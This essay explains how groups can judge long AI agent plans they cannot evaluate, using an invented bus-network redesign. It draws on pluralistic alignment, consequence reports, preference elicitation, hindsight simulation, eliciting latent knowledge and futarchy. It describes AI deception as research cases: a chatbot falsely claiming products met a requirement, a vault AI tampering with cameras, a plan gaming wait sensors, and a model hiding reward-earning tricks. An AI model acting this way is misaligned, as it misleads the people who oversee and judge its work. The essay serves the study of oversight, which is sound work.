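# Eliciting group judgments on AI agent plans that people cannot evaluate

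## Plans, outcomes and the people affected

Eliciting group judgments on AI agent plans means finding out whether a group would want an AI agent to carry out a plan when few members can tell from the plan's steps how it would affect them. An AI agent is a system that does more than answer questions: it acts towards a goal, for instance by running software or sending instructions. The problem arises whenever one plan affects many people, as a new bus timetable does. Work on the problem draws on two fields of AI research, pluralistic alignment and scalable oversight, and on the older theory of voting.

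### How long the plans have become

People can check a five-step plan by reading it, but agents now do much longer work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of this work with what it calls the time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set. For each agent, it then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

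In March 2025 the longest time horizon for an AI model was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) describes a horizon of about a working week. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

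These numbers somewhat overstate what the agents can do, because a 50% horizon means failure half the time and everyday work is messier than a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. The agents' 50% horizon on that company's real work is therefore still a few hours.

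AI models also do worse on work that calls for judgment than on work a computer can check. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The gap is narrowing, since METR now rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, against "clearly below" it a year earlier. Deciding whether a bus network serves a town well also calls for judgment, because no automatic test settles the question and the answer depends partly on what residents want.

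### A plan for a town's buses

Take an invented town whose council asks an agent to redesign the bus network. The agent drafts 300 steps, which include moving stops, rewriting drivers' rosters and changing the charging schedule at the depot. Its forecast looks like this:

| | Today | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 18 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Last bus | 22:00 | 01:00 |
| Homes within 400 m of a stop | 90% | 78% |
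| Yearly cost per household | 200 euros | 215 euros |

Three groups have the most at stake. Shift workers gain a bus home after midnight. School families gain shorter waits on cold mornings, and the 15 euros will noticeably affect some of their budgets. Older residents have little use for a bus at one in the morning, and a longer walk to the stop may lead them to give up the bus entirely.

The 300 steps are the *plan*, a sequence of actions that an agent proposes to carry out. Plans are often too long or too technical for the people affected to follow. An *outcome* is a state of the world that a plan may bring about and that people can care about directly. Nearly all residents could say whether they would mind a longer walk, though few could say whether the new charging schedule is wise. A *consequence report* is a description of a plan's likely outcomes and their probabilities, written for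 the people who will judge the plan. The table is a crude consequence report that leaves out the probabilities.

A *stakeholder* is anyone affected by the plan, with or without a say in it, so a cleaner who commutes from the next village counts. A *principal* is a person or body that the agent acts for and answers to, in this case the council. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) also allows people whom a system merely affects to count as principals. The narrower sense distinguishes the council, which can give the agent orders, from the cleaner, who can't.

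*Elicitation* is any procedure for getting people to state a preference or judgment. It may be a vote, an interview, or a trade-off question, such as how much further someone would walk in return for a midnight bus. An *aggregation rule*, such as majority voting, turns individual judgments into one group decision.

### Many values and one action

Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gave the field its usual vocabulary. It defines three forms of pluralism, each for a model that receives a query and returns a response.

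An *Overton-pluralistic* model returns all the reasonable answers to a query. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A *steerably pluralistic* model receives a perspective along with the query, such as a culture, a political school or a single value, and gives a response that faithfully reflects it. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each response as often as a reference population would.

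Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three kinds of pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Overton pluralism requires the model to cover the defensible positions, which are to expand them broadly, to expand them with exemptions, and to keep things as they are. Under steerable pluralism, a model instructed to prioritize access for people with limited mobility has to reason coherently from that priority. Distributional pluralism requires the model's answers to split 50, 30 and 20 percent over the three positions if the population does.

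This works for answers because one answer can include several views, and two people can receive different answers. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) observes that developers usually treat the three forms as ways of producing responses. But a city either closes a street to cars or leaves it open, and the result is the same for everyone who lives there.

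The bus plan is similar. An Overton-style list of reasonable networks would still leave the council to choose one. Steering could produce a network for each household's priorities, but the town can run only one of them. To match the distribution of opinion, the council would have to draw a network by lot, and if it drew the one that 20% of residents favour, the other 80% would have to ride it. Sorensen and colleagues themselves regard randomness as undesirable where a system's behaviour needs tight control. Pluralistic alignment developed partly as an objection to averaging people's preferences into a single target, but Wu and Bodhwani accept that aggregation can be useful when a system must choose an action. A plan that binds everyone needs some aggregation rule, even if the rule is only that the council decides.

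The three forms can still inform a decision. For example, a model that predicts residents' opinions might serve as a cheap poll. Wu and Bodhwani give a reason to use such predictions carefully. Suppose two groups of equal size support a proposal at rates of 80% and 20%, and a model swaps the two rates. It correctly predicts 50% support across the whole population, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 points. A council that looked only at the total would miss these errors.

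Because agents keep track of a changing situation, use tools and hand subtasks to other components, conflicts between values can arise in the middle of their work. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, conclude that pluralistic alignment for agents has to cover how a system resolves such conflicts and when it brings people back in, as well as its final output.

One reason not to let the agent weigh everyone's interests by itself is that current models do this erratically. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine leading models on three simulated dilemmas. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak, has orders to wait for legal review, and sees evidence that waiting will do harm. The researchers wrote five versions of each dilemma that differed only in wording and ran each version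 100 times at every level of severity. In the worst case, the share of runs in which the agent took the action differed by 99 percentage points between wordings. These were scripted yes-or-no choices under time pressure, and an agent drafting a bus network can deliberate more. Still, a town would be unwise to base a binding decision on a verdict that may depend on how somebody phrased the request.

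That leaves the judgment with people, who need help to make it. *Scalable oversight* methods let people supervise AI work they could not check unaided. A council officer with a free afternoon can't retrace 27 hours of expert work, so the officer relies on tools that find the doubtful steps, or on a second AI system that criticises the first. Much of this research assumes one overseer and a question with a right answer, such as whether code runs or a proof is valid. Some questions about the bus plan are of this kind, such as whether the rosters respect the legal limits on drivers' hours. But residents can reasonably disagree about whether a later last bus is better than a nearer stop, and making one overseer better informed does not settle whose preference should win.

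### The problem stated formally

A short formula separates what the residents know from what the agent knows. The value of plan *p* to person *i* is

$$V_i(p) = \sum_o P(o \mid p)\, u_i(o)$$

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, each of which is a complete result, such as 11-minute waits together with the loss of the nearest stop. $P(o \mid p)$ is the probability that the plan leads to that result, and $u_i(o)$ is how good or bad the result is for person *i*. The person has some information about $u_i$ and the agent has some about $P$, but neither has both. The consequence report connects the two.

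Suppose an older resident now lives within 400 m of a stop. Compared with today's service, she values the shorter wait at +1 and losing her stop at −10, and she doesn't care about late buses or the 15 euros. If no home gains a stop, 12 of every 90 homes that now have one nearby will lose it, so her risk is about 13%. The plan's value to her is 1 − (12/90 × 10), or about −0.33, so she should vote no.

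Three things can go wrong, and each can turn her no into a yes:

- Her $u_i$ may be unsteady. If on another day she puts the loss of the stop at −5, the total comes to +0.33.
- The agent's $P$ may be wrong. If it forecasts that 84% of homes will keep a stop nearby when the truth is 78%, her apparent risk halves and the total is again +0.33.
- The report may mislead her although every figure in it is correct. If it gives the waits and the late buses and leaves out the distances (a case of selective framing, which steers a judgment through the choice of true facts), she will reckon the plan at +1.

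These problems need different remedies. A better forecast won't help a resident who hasn't made up her mind. Patient interviewing might, but it won't correct a bad forecast. Unsteady values are the hardest of the three problems to resolve in principle, because it may be unclear whether −5 or −10 is her real view.

All of this can happen without the agent having bad intentions. Drawing on economics, LaCroix points out that an agent can fail its principal even when the two want the same thing, because one knows what the other doesn't. Economists distinguish several such gaps in knowledge, and all of them could arise in the bus plan. The council can't observe whether each of the 300 steps serves the town (moral hazard). It can't fully assess the agent's forecasting skill before handing over the job (adverse selection). And residents may see that their walk has grown longer without being able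 to prove to an auditor that the agent broke its brief (non-verifiability).

Suppose the council learns each group's true value for the plan: +6 for shift workers, +2 for school families and −3 for older residents, with today's service at zero and the groups equal in size. The decision still depends on how the council combines these values. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, describe three ways for an acting agent to combine the values of the people around it, and the council could use the same methods. The first is to take the average, which is about +1.7, so the plan goes ahead. The second is to use only the value for the worst-off group, which is −3, so the buses stay as they are. The third is to count losses but treat gains as zero, which gives an average of −1, so the buses also stay as they are.

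The weight given to each person's interests matters as much as the formula. In an example from the same paper, an agent and Bob both want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses Alice's flowers. An agent that gives Alice no weight tramples them. With a weight of 1, it walks around them. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces Bob to take the long way too. Bob's own weight is the same throughout, so his longer route results from the weight somebody chose for Alice.

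### Five answers

Researchers and public bodies have five broad ways to get a usable judgment in this situation. People can judge the consequence report and ignore the steps, on the theory that they know what they think about outcomes far better than about depot schedules. The public can set aims and limits before the agent starts, such as a longest acceptable walk to a stop, so that someone only has to check whether the plan meets them. AI critics can search the plan for faults and present them to human judges, for instance through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Representatives, human or artificial, can study the plan on behalf of everyone else. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes a trial in which 746 participants preferred AI agents that stood for diverse perspectives to a process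 with a single AI. Finally, the town can refuse the 300-step plan and have the agent change one bus line at a time, in ways the council can undo, so that residents judge what has already happened to them.

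## The case for judging reported consequences

The argument for consequence reports relies on a division of labour in which the agent forecasts its plan's outcomes and residents decide what those outcomes are worth to them.

Decision analysis, the study of how to make hard choices systematically, has worked this way for half a century. In their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out how to score options on several goals and how to find out what someone would give up on one goal to gain on another. Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) added that people should work out what they want to achieve before they look at the options, because a ready-made list may be too narrow.

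Governments have used a public version of this idea since 1970, when the National Environmental Policy Act took effect in the United States. Before going ahead with a major project that would significantly affect the environment, such as a highway, a federal agency must write an environmental impact statement covering the project's likely effects, unavoidable harms and alternatives. People who live along a proposed highway can then object to the noise without checking the engineering.

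The precedent also has two weaknesses that carry over to AI agents. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the act requires agencies to disclose harm but lets them go ahead anyway, so even a good report needs a decision rule to go with it. And the agency that wants the highway usually writes the statement or supervises the writing, just as the AI agent would describe its own bus plan.

### From a plan to a score

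The agent first has to simulate the plan. For the buses, that could mean running the new timetable through a traffic model many times, with different weather, breakdowns and passenger numbers. *Dyna-Mind* (2025) grades forecasts by extracting the situations that an agent predicts after each action, carrying out the actions, and having a language model score the match between prediction and result from 0 to 1. The council can't try out the whole plan just to grade the forecast, but it could test the agent on timetable changes from earlier years.

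The next step is to choose attributes, which are measurable stand-ins for the things people care about. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (Bergup, Finke and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find them. Ruhr University Bochum in Germany needs a carbon-free energy supply for a campus with 37,600 students. The researchers interviewed 16 people, including students, building managers and a climate group, and turned their concerns into 11 attributes. For example, "quality of stay on campus" became a score for the space that the equipment takes up and a count of truck deliveries per year. A computer model then generated 691 possible energy systems, and the researchers calculated how each performed on the attributes. Nobody had to compare the equipment in all 691 systems. In earlier work by Esser and colleagues, stakeholders who were given a large set of such alternatives found it hard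 to interpret.

The report also needs to give a range for each attribute and indicate how certain the forecast is. For most of their predictions, Bergup and colleagues used a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% of the predicted value. For scores based on expert opinion, they used the range from the lowest to the highest estimate.

Language models need extra care at this step because the probabilities they give depend on how the question is asked. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), researchers asked three model configurations for a single number, and 25% to 42% of the answers were extreme (5% or less, or 95% or more). When the models instead listed five estimates with weights and the researchers took the weighted mean, the extreme share fell to 4% to 14%. Less extreme numbers are not necessarily more accurate, so a council would do well to fix one way of asking and compare the forecasts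 with what happens.

*Swing weighting* turns residents' trade-offs into numbers. A shift worker imagines the worst service in the table, with 18-minute waits, a last bus at 22:00, 78% of homes near a stop and a cost of 215 euros. She then chooses the one attribute she would most like to move from its worst level to its best. She picks the last bus, and that swing gets 100 points. She rates the other swings against it, giving 40 points to the wait, 40 to the cost and 20 to access (the share of homes near a stop). Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for the last bus, 0.2 for the wait, 0.2 for cost and 0.1 for access.

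These weights apply only to the swings in the table. The UK government's guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, stresses that a weight should reflect the gap between the best and worst options as well as the importance of the criterion. Suppose an older resident gives access a weight of 0.6 when the choice is between keeping 90% and 78% of homes near a stop. If the lower figure were 84%, the swing would be half as big and her weight should fall to about 0.43 (0.3 out of a new total of 0.7). Asking people only how important access is would miss this. The UK Treasury's 2020 manual on appraising public spending, as quoted in Designing Buildings' *Multi criteria decision analysis*, permits swing weighting under an experienced facilitator but rejects simple weighting and scoring as a valid method.

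The last step is a weighted sum:

$$u_i(o) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j(o)$$

Here $v_j(o)$ is outcome *o*'s score on attribute *j*, from 0 for the worst level in the table to 1 for the best, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight person *i* gives the attribute. An 11-minute wait scores 1 and an 18-minute wait scores 0. If every minute counts the same, a 14-minute wait scores 4/7, or about 0.57. The sum is the $u_i$ that the earlier formula for the value of a plan did not define.

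In the bus example, the plan has the best level of wait and night service and the worst level of access and cost. Today's service is the reverse. Assume for simplicity that everyone in a group has the same weights:

| | Wait | Night service | Access | Cost | Score of the plan | Score of today's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift workers | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| School families | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
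| Older residents | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

These scores treat the forecast as certain. Suppose a shortage of drivers might leave the waits at 18 minutes. School families would then score the plan at 0.1 + 0.5*q*, where *q* is the chance that waits do get shorter. They score today's service at 0.4, so they should support the plan only if *q* is above 60%. If the report left out probabilities, they could not tell whether to support it.

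The council can reuse the weights, which is a big practical advantage. If the agent later proposes a compromise that keeps 84% of homes near a stop, with 14-minute waits and the same late buses and cost, the council can compute the new scores without another round of interviews: 0.66 for shift workers, 0.49 for school families and 0.41 for older residents. The first two groups still prefer this to today's service, and the older residents' loss shrinks by about a third.

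The weighted sum assumes that a gain on one attribute can make up for a loss on another at a fixed rate. Some people reject this, for instance because they think no saving in time could justify cutting an old person off from the bus. Bergup and colleagues asked their participants about such cases and used a more flexible formula, which can make a poor result on one attribute count for more than it would in the weighted sum.

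### A test on heart transplants

The most thorough recent attempt to base a policy on people's views about outcomes deals with allocating donor hearts. Earlier researchers had asked people which of two patients should receive an organ. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, object that this confuses means with ends. Someone might pick the sicker patient because they mistakenly believe that doing so saves the most lives.

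Participants were instead asked about the results of a whole allocation system. In one comparison, option B had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than option A, and recipients gained more years of life. But a smaller share of patients from disadvantaged communities received a transplant under B (57.2%, compared with 62.6% under A). Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

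Each answer rules out some weights. If an older resident in the bus example would rather keep her stop than have both shorter waits and later buses, her weight for access must be larger than the other two weights combined. The software picks each new question to shrink the set of possible weights. The 26 participants needed about 40 questions each, with a range of 17 to 74.

The method simplifies preferences to a weighted sum, and there is a mathematical reason to want some simplification. The researchers prove that if preferences can take any form in which more of a good thing is never worse, the information needed to find the best outcome for just two people can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. Weighted sums also predicted people's choices fairly well, matching 76% of answers on ten new questions per person, or 80% excluding the "too close to call" ones. Among the 13 people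 who had written explanations, weighted sums matched 82% of answers, while the best language model that could read those explanations matched 79%.

Zilberstein and colleagues then averaged the weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting score. In a simulation with real patient records from 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the score that perfect foresight would have allowed, compared with 66% for the current US policy.

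That gap is weaker evidence for elicitation than it looks. A crude policy that always gives the heart to the patient with the most years to gain, and ignores everything else participants cared about, reached 92%. The elicited trade-offs mostly improved fairness, raising the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities from 60.8% under the crude policy to 66.2%. The researchers also measured success by the same weights they had used to build the policy, and did not ask participants whether they would approve of the result. The participants came from academic communities, and the study dropped those who quit, who on average stopped after about eight questions.

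Forty questions per person would be a lot to ask of a whole town. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests a shorter method that asks each person for between one and eight comparisons and keeps every set of weights that fits the answers. If no weights fit, a weighted sum does not describe that person's preferences, and the council would know not to rely on one. But weights that fit can still give wrong predictions, so the researchers recommend checking them separately.

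### Judging with simulated hindsight

People usually have to judge a plan before they experience its results, and a glowing description can raise their opinion of the plan without improving it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect in chatbots. Developers commonly train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training makes the chatbot give more of the kinds they rate highly. If people give their ratings at the end of a conversation, training rewards the chatbot for raising their hopes.

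Liang and colleagues distinguish two quantities. The *foresight value* is how good the person expects the result to be, given what she believes after the conversation. The *hindsight value* is how good the result would be for her according to a world model, meaning a simulator of what happens next. In simplified notation:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

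Both are averages of *U*(*s*), the person's expected utility if the world is in state *s*, but one uses probabilities from the person's belief *b* and the other uses probabilities from the simulator's forecast *P*. Exaggerating lets a chatbot change *b* but not *P*, as long as the simulator never receives the conversation as input. So if people rate the chatbot after seeing the simulated outcome, exaggerating doesn't improve its rating. The simulator may still be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the person, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort its advice.

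*Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS) trains a chatbot on ratings given after the consequences of its advice have been simulated. The chatbot advises a shopper, who buys something or walks away. A simulator then works out whether the purchase meets the shopper's needs, and the shopper rates the advice only after that. During training, a larger language model played both the shopper and the simulator. In one example, a customer required 8K resolution, which none of the three televisions on offer had. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of them had it, while the one trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did.

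The researchers then had 200 people shop with one or the other chatbot. Participants rated the advice before and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could return the item.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
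| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True utility is −1 for an item that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable item, it is the lowest available price divided by the price paid. The ratings before the outcome were almost identical, so participants could not tell the bad adviser from the good one by first impressions.

The simulator does not need to be very good. In a separate test with simulated shoppers, true utility was 0.12 with a small model as the simulator, 0.18 with a large one, and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

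This is encouraging for consequence reports, but the study tested individual shoppers rather than groups. Each shopper had one clear requirement and learned almost at once whether the product met it, whereas a new bus network affects thousands of people differently and over years. The participants also saw the actual facts about their purchase. Simulated outcomes appeared only in training, so the study did not test how well people judge a simulated future.

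The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after *N* steps changes the comparison between two policies by at most $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$ times the gap between the best and worst possible single step, where γ is the discount factor. If residents value each month of bus service at 90% of the month before, a simulation that stops after 12 months could be off by up to the difference between 2.5 months of the best service and 2.5 months of the worst. After 36 months, the possible error falls to about 0.2 months.

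The planning agent must also have no influence over the simulator. Even that may not be enough, because an agent that searches thousands of bus plans for the best simulated result will tend to pick plans that the simulator scores too highly.

### Who picks the attributes

Suppose the council's report leaves out access. Older residents' weights for the wait and cost, originally 0.2 each, become 0.5 each so that they again add up to 1. Their scores for the plan and today's service, which were 0.2 and 0.8, both become 0.5. The plan's score rises from 0.6 to 0.75 among school families and from 0.7 to 0.78 among shift workers. If the council averages the three groups' scores, the plan and today's service tie at 0.5 under the full report, but the plan leads by about two to one under the shortened one, even though every figure in it is true. An agent or a council could leave out access on purpose,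 but an honest drafter who never thought about walking distance would produce the same result.

A poorly chosen attribute can do similar damage. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, uses the term *ontological flattening* for turning a contested idea into a fixed technical category that people treat as neutral and find hard to challenge. One of Mushkani's examples is a model that rates how inclusive a street is from photographs. Participants had linked inclusivity to accessibility, activity, acceptance, safety and belonging, but the model could come to give high ratings to streets that merely look attractive. "Homes within 400 m of a stop" has the same weakness. An older resident may care more about a steep hill or a missing bench, and no weight she gave that attribute would express this concern.

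Mushkani's remedy is to give the people affected a right to contest the categories, with public reasons for each choice and a record of the alternatives the designers rejected. The Bochum study partly did this by drawing its attributes from interviews. In the transplant study, the six attributes came from clinical experts and earlier research, and participants could only weigh them. But more open lists take more effort. Zilberstein and colleagues show that the number of questions needed to determine someone's weights grows at least in proportion to the number of attributes. If a town accepted every suggestion, its report would also soon become too long for most people to finish.

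### Harms that nobody asks about

Even a fair list of attributes covers only what somebody thought to ask the agent about. For example, moving the depot's charging to the small hours might keep neighbours awake. If the agent's task was to shorten waits, it may never have computed the noise, in which case even an honest report would leave it out.

Asking the agent what else residents would want to know helps with familiar side effects such as noise, since a model can draw on a century of complaints about bus depots. It helps less with unfamiliar ones. The agent needs a good idea of what residents value to pick the relevant facts out of thousands of small changes, and the council was consulting residents to learn what they value. Several different models, each prompted to look for harm, would probably catch more than one would, though they could all miss the same harm.

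### When people lack the concept

A report has to use ideas that its readers already have. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has examined what happens when an AI's model of the world contains things that the human model lacks. For example, the AI's model might include bacteria when people have never heard of them. A report in terms people know would then describe an epidemic as a run of unexplained bad luck in which people fall ill, and would leave out the information that would let them see the harm coming.

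Christiano first expected this to be a severe problem but now tentatively thinks it is probably manageable. An event people can't understand matters to them only if it has consequences they can understand, and a report can describe those consequences. For example, people who don't know germ theory can still object to a plan that would make Alice ill.

The bus plan suggests that this reply is right, but that the translation succeeds only if the report goes beyond the summary figures people are used to seeing. The agent's model might contain a pattern in how delays spread through the network that transport planners have no name for. The agent could still report that every bus would run 20 minutes late on one winter morning in ten, which the average wait of 11 minutes would hide.

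### Reporting what looks good

A harder objection is that an agent may have the relevant information and still leave it out of its report. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this with an AI that guards a diamond by controlling a vault full of machinery. Its action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they watch the camera footage that the AI predicts for each sequence and approve the sequences whose footage looks good. This is the same procedure as judging a consequence report, and it fails if a sequence swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, because the footage still looks good even though the diamond is gone.

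The town could have the same problem. Suppose sensors at the stops record how long people wait. A plan could lower the recorded average to 11 minutes by changing which buses the sensors count. A forecast of the recorded waits would be accurate, and residents who saw only that forecast would approve.

To predict the footage correctly, the AI must in some sense have represented the tampering. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training it to report such facts. The obvious approach is to reward correct answers about simple situations, where people are sure of the truth, but this doesn't guarantee honesty in hard cases because two very different systems would pass the training. A *direct translator* reports what the AI's own model contains, while a *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers differ only when a plan would fool people,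 which is when the report matters most, so training data from cases people judge correctly can't distinguish the two.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose a training method depends only on behaviour and doesn't favour any of the systems that perform equally well. It can't guarantee an honest system if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern the system can learn, because every system that fully masters the task will then copy the evaluator's judgments, including the errors. Council officers surely make some systematic mistakes about buses, so this second case may be more realistic.

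The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often dishonest systems would arise. Training might favour direct translators for reasons that the theorem leaves out. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings. However, Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI share the same concepts, so the bacteria problem would be an additional difficulty.

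Experiments this year give some grounds for hope. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trained a second, "honest" persona into a model that hides the tricks it uses to earn reward. When switched on, the persona detected those tricks with 96% accuracy. The researchers concede that it relied partly on shortcuts, so the figure overstates how much came from the model's own knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under many levels of oversight quality, then asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. No such evaluator exists to check the answers, so this method too relies on the model generalising correctly.

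For now, a town can rely less on the agent by preferring attributes that people can check without it. Anyone with a map can count the homes within 400 m of a stop, and volunteers with watches can time the waits. The agent's forecast of how many older residents will stop taking the bus is much harder to check, so the council should trust it less.

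## The case for letting the public set aims and limits

With consequence reports, residents still have to judge every plan, and a town that uses agents for its buses, bins and street lights might soon have several plans a week. The council could instead ask residents to choose only the aims and the limits that no plan may cross, and leave the means to experts or agents. For the buses, the aims might be shorter waits and later service, and one limit might be that at least 85% of homes keep a stop within 400 m. Residents would then never have to look at the 300 steps, or even at the forecast.

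### Citizens choose the ends

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano defends this division of labour in detail in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012). (He is not Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who worked on eliciting latent knowledge.) He argues that understanding law and policy is a full-time job, and most people already have another one. This limits talented people too, and a physicist understands economics no better than anyone else. But people learn a lot about their own values and interests just by living, so choosing aims is the part of politics they are best prepared for. They also have more reason to want an equal say in it, because a choice of aims reflects the interests of whoever makes it much more than a scientific theory does.

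Thomas Christiano uses "aims" to mean goals, the trade-offs between them, and the limits on what a government may do to reach them. On this view, an older resident should have a say in how many minutes of waiting a lost stop is worth, but she doesn't need a say in the depot's charging schedule.

The arrangement fails if experts pursue aims of their own, or if officials ignore what the experts know. Thomas Christiano describes four mechanisms that can prevent this:

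- *Solidarity.* People who share a background or political goals can trust each other without constant monitoring. A transport planner who belongs to a riders' association is an example.
- *Overlapping understanding.* An economist explains a finding to a policy analyst, who explains it to a journalist, who explains it to voters. Each step loses some content, but people along the chain can also notice when the economist has gone wrong.
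- *Competition.* Rival parties have their own experts, who gain by exposing the other side's mistakes.
- *Sanctions.* Experts who make clear errors lose their reputation, advisers lose access, and politicians lose office.

Together these act as a filter. A politician often can't tell why one economic theory is better than another, but can stick to theories that have substantial support among economists. The politician's choice among these theories may be fairly arbitrary, and Thomas Christiano accepts this.

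He also admits that the arrangement depends on officials faithfully pursuing citizens' aims, which he calls "a very big if", and he doubts that parties and interest groups in existing societies represent everyone adequately. So he has citizens do more than choose aims. They also judge whether the government has pursued those aims, and they supply experts with problems and counterexamples. For example, a bus driver might tell the experts that the model's turnaround times never hold in snow.

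*The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2015) calls the position "reliability democracy" and sets out the usual objections to giving experts a privileged role. One is that nobody is an expert on what is good for other people, which Thomas Christiano avoids by leaving values to citizens. Another is that experts have class interests and blind spots, which competition is supposed to correct. A third, more serious objection is that the institutions that turn expertise into decisions may distort it even when the experts are neutral, and all four mechanisms depend on such institutions.

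They would also work less well on an AI agent than on a human planner. An agent doesn't use the town's buses, so any loyalty it has to residents' aims has to come from its training. It has no career to lose, although its developer can lose the contract. The chain of understanding may fail at the start if nobody can follow the 300 steps well enough to explain them. Competition probably carries over best, because the council could ask agents from rival developers to find faults in each other's plans, though the rivals might miss the same faults.

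### Futarchy

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) proposes a form of government called *futarchy*, in which the public's elected representatives define a measure of welfare and the government uses betting markets to determine which policies would raise it. He assumes that democracies go wrong largely because they fail to use information that somebody has, and that betting markets are the best way known to collect it. In the studies he cites, markets were more accurate than national polls on US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons, and more accurate than Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. He also assumes that people can tell afterwards whether a country has done well, since otherwise nobody could settle the bets.

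The bus plan would go through futarchy like this:

1. *The town votes on a measure.* Suppose it gives a weight of 0.3 to the wait, 0.2 to night service, 0.3 to access and 0.2 to cost, which are the averages of the three groups' weights. Auditors will calculate the resulting score, *W*, two years after the decision. It runs from 0 to 1.
2. *Two markets open.* In the first, people trade a contract that pays *W* euros if the council adopts the plan. If the council doesn't adopt it, the trades are off and buyers get their money back. In the second market, the trades stand only if the town keeps today's service.
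3. *Traders bet.* The agent's forecast implies that *W* will be 0.50 under the plan. But the town's drivers know that many of their colleagues are about to retire, and they see a 40% chance that waits will stay at 18 minutes. They expect a *W* of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38, so they sell until the price drops to about 38 cents.
4. *The higher forecast wins.* The contract for today's service trades at 50 cents, so the town keeps its present network.

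In symbols, the town adopts a new policy *N* in place of the status quo *Q* only if

$$\mathbb{E}[W \mid N] > \mathbb{E}[W \mid Q]$$

and the difference is clear. For a plan that nobody can follow, this has an obvious appeal. The drivers never read the 300 steps, yet what they knew changed the decision, and the agent's optimistic forecast had no special authority.

Deciding how big a price difference counts as clear is a problem for a town. Hanson suggests, as an example, that the gap should be at least twice the spread between offers to buy and offers to sell, in each of two consecutive weeks. Suppose the town solves its driver shortage and considers the compromise with 14-minute waits and 84% of homes near a stop. The compromise should trade at about 52 cents, against 50 for today's service. With a spread of 2 cents, it would need a lead of 4 cents, so the town would reject a plan that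 traders expect to be better. Hanson proposes bundling small choices into a general policy, such as a rule for all timetable changes, so that their combined effect is large enough to show up in prices.

### Thin markets and manipulation

A market with few traders may give a poor forecast. Hanson replies that a market which decides something important can't stay small for long, because anyone able to move its price cheaply would attract others to bet against them. He also cites laboratory markets that worked well with only four traders.

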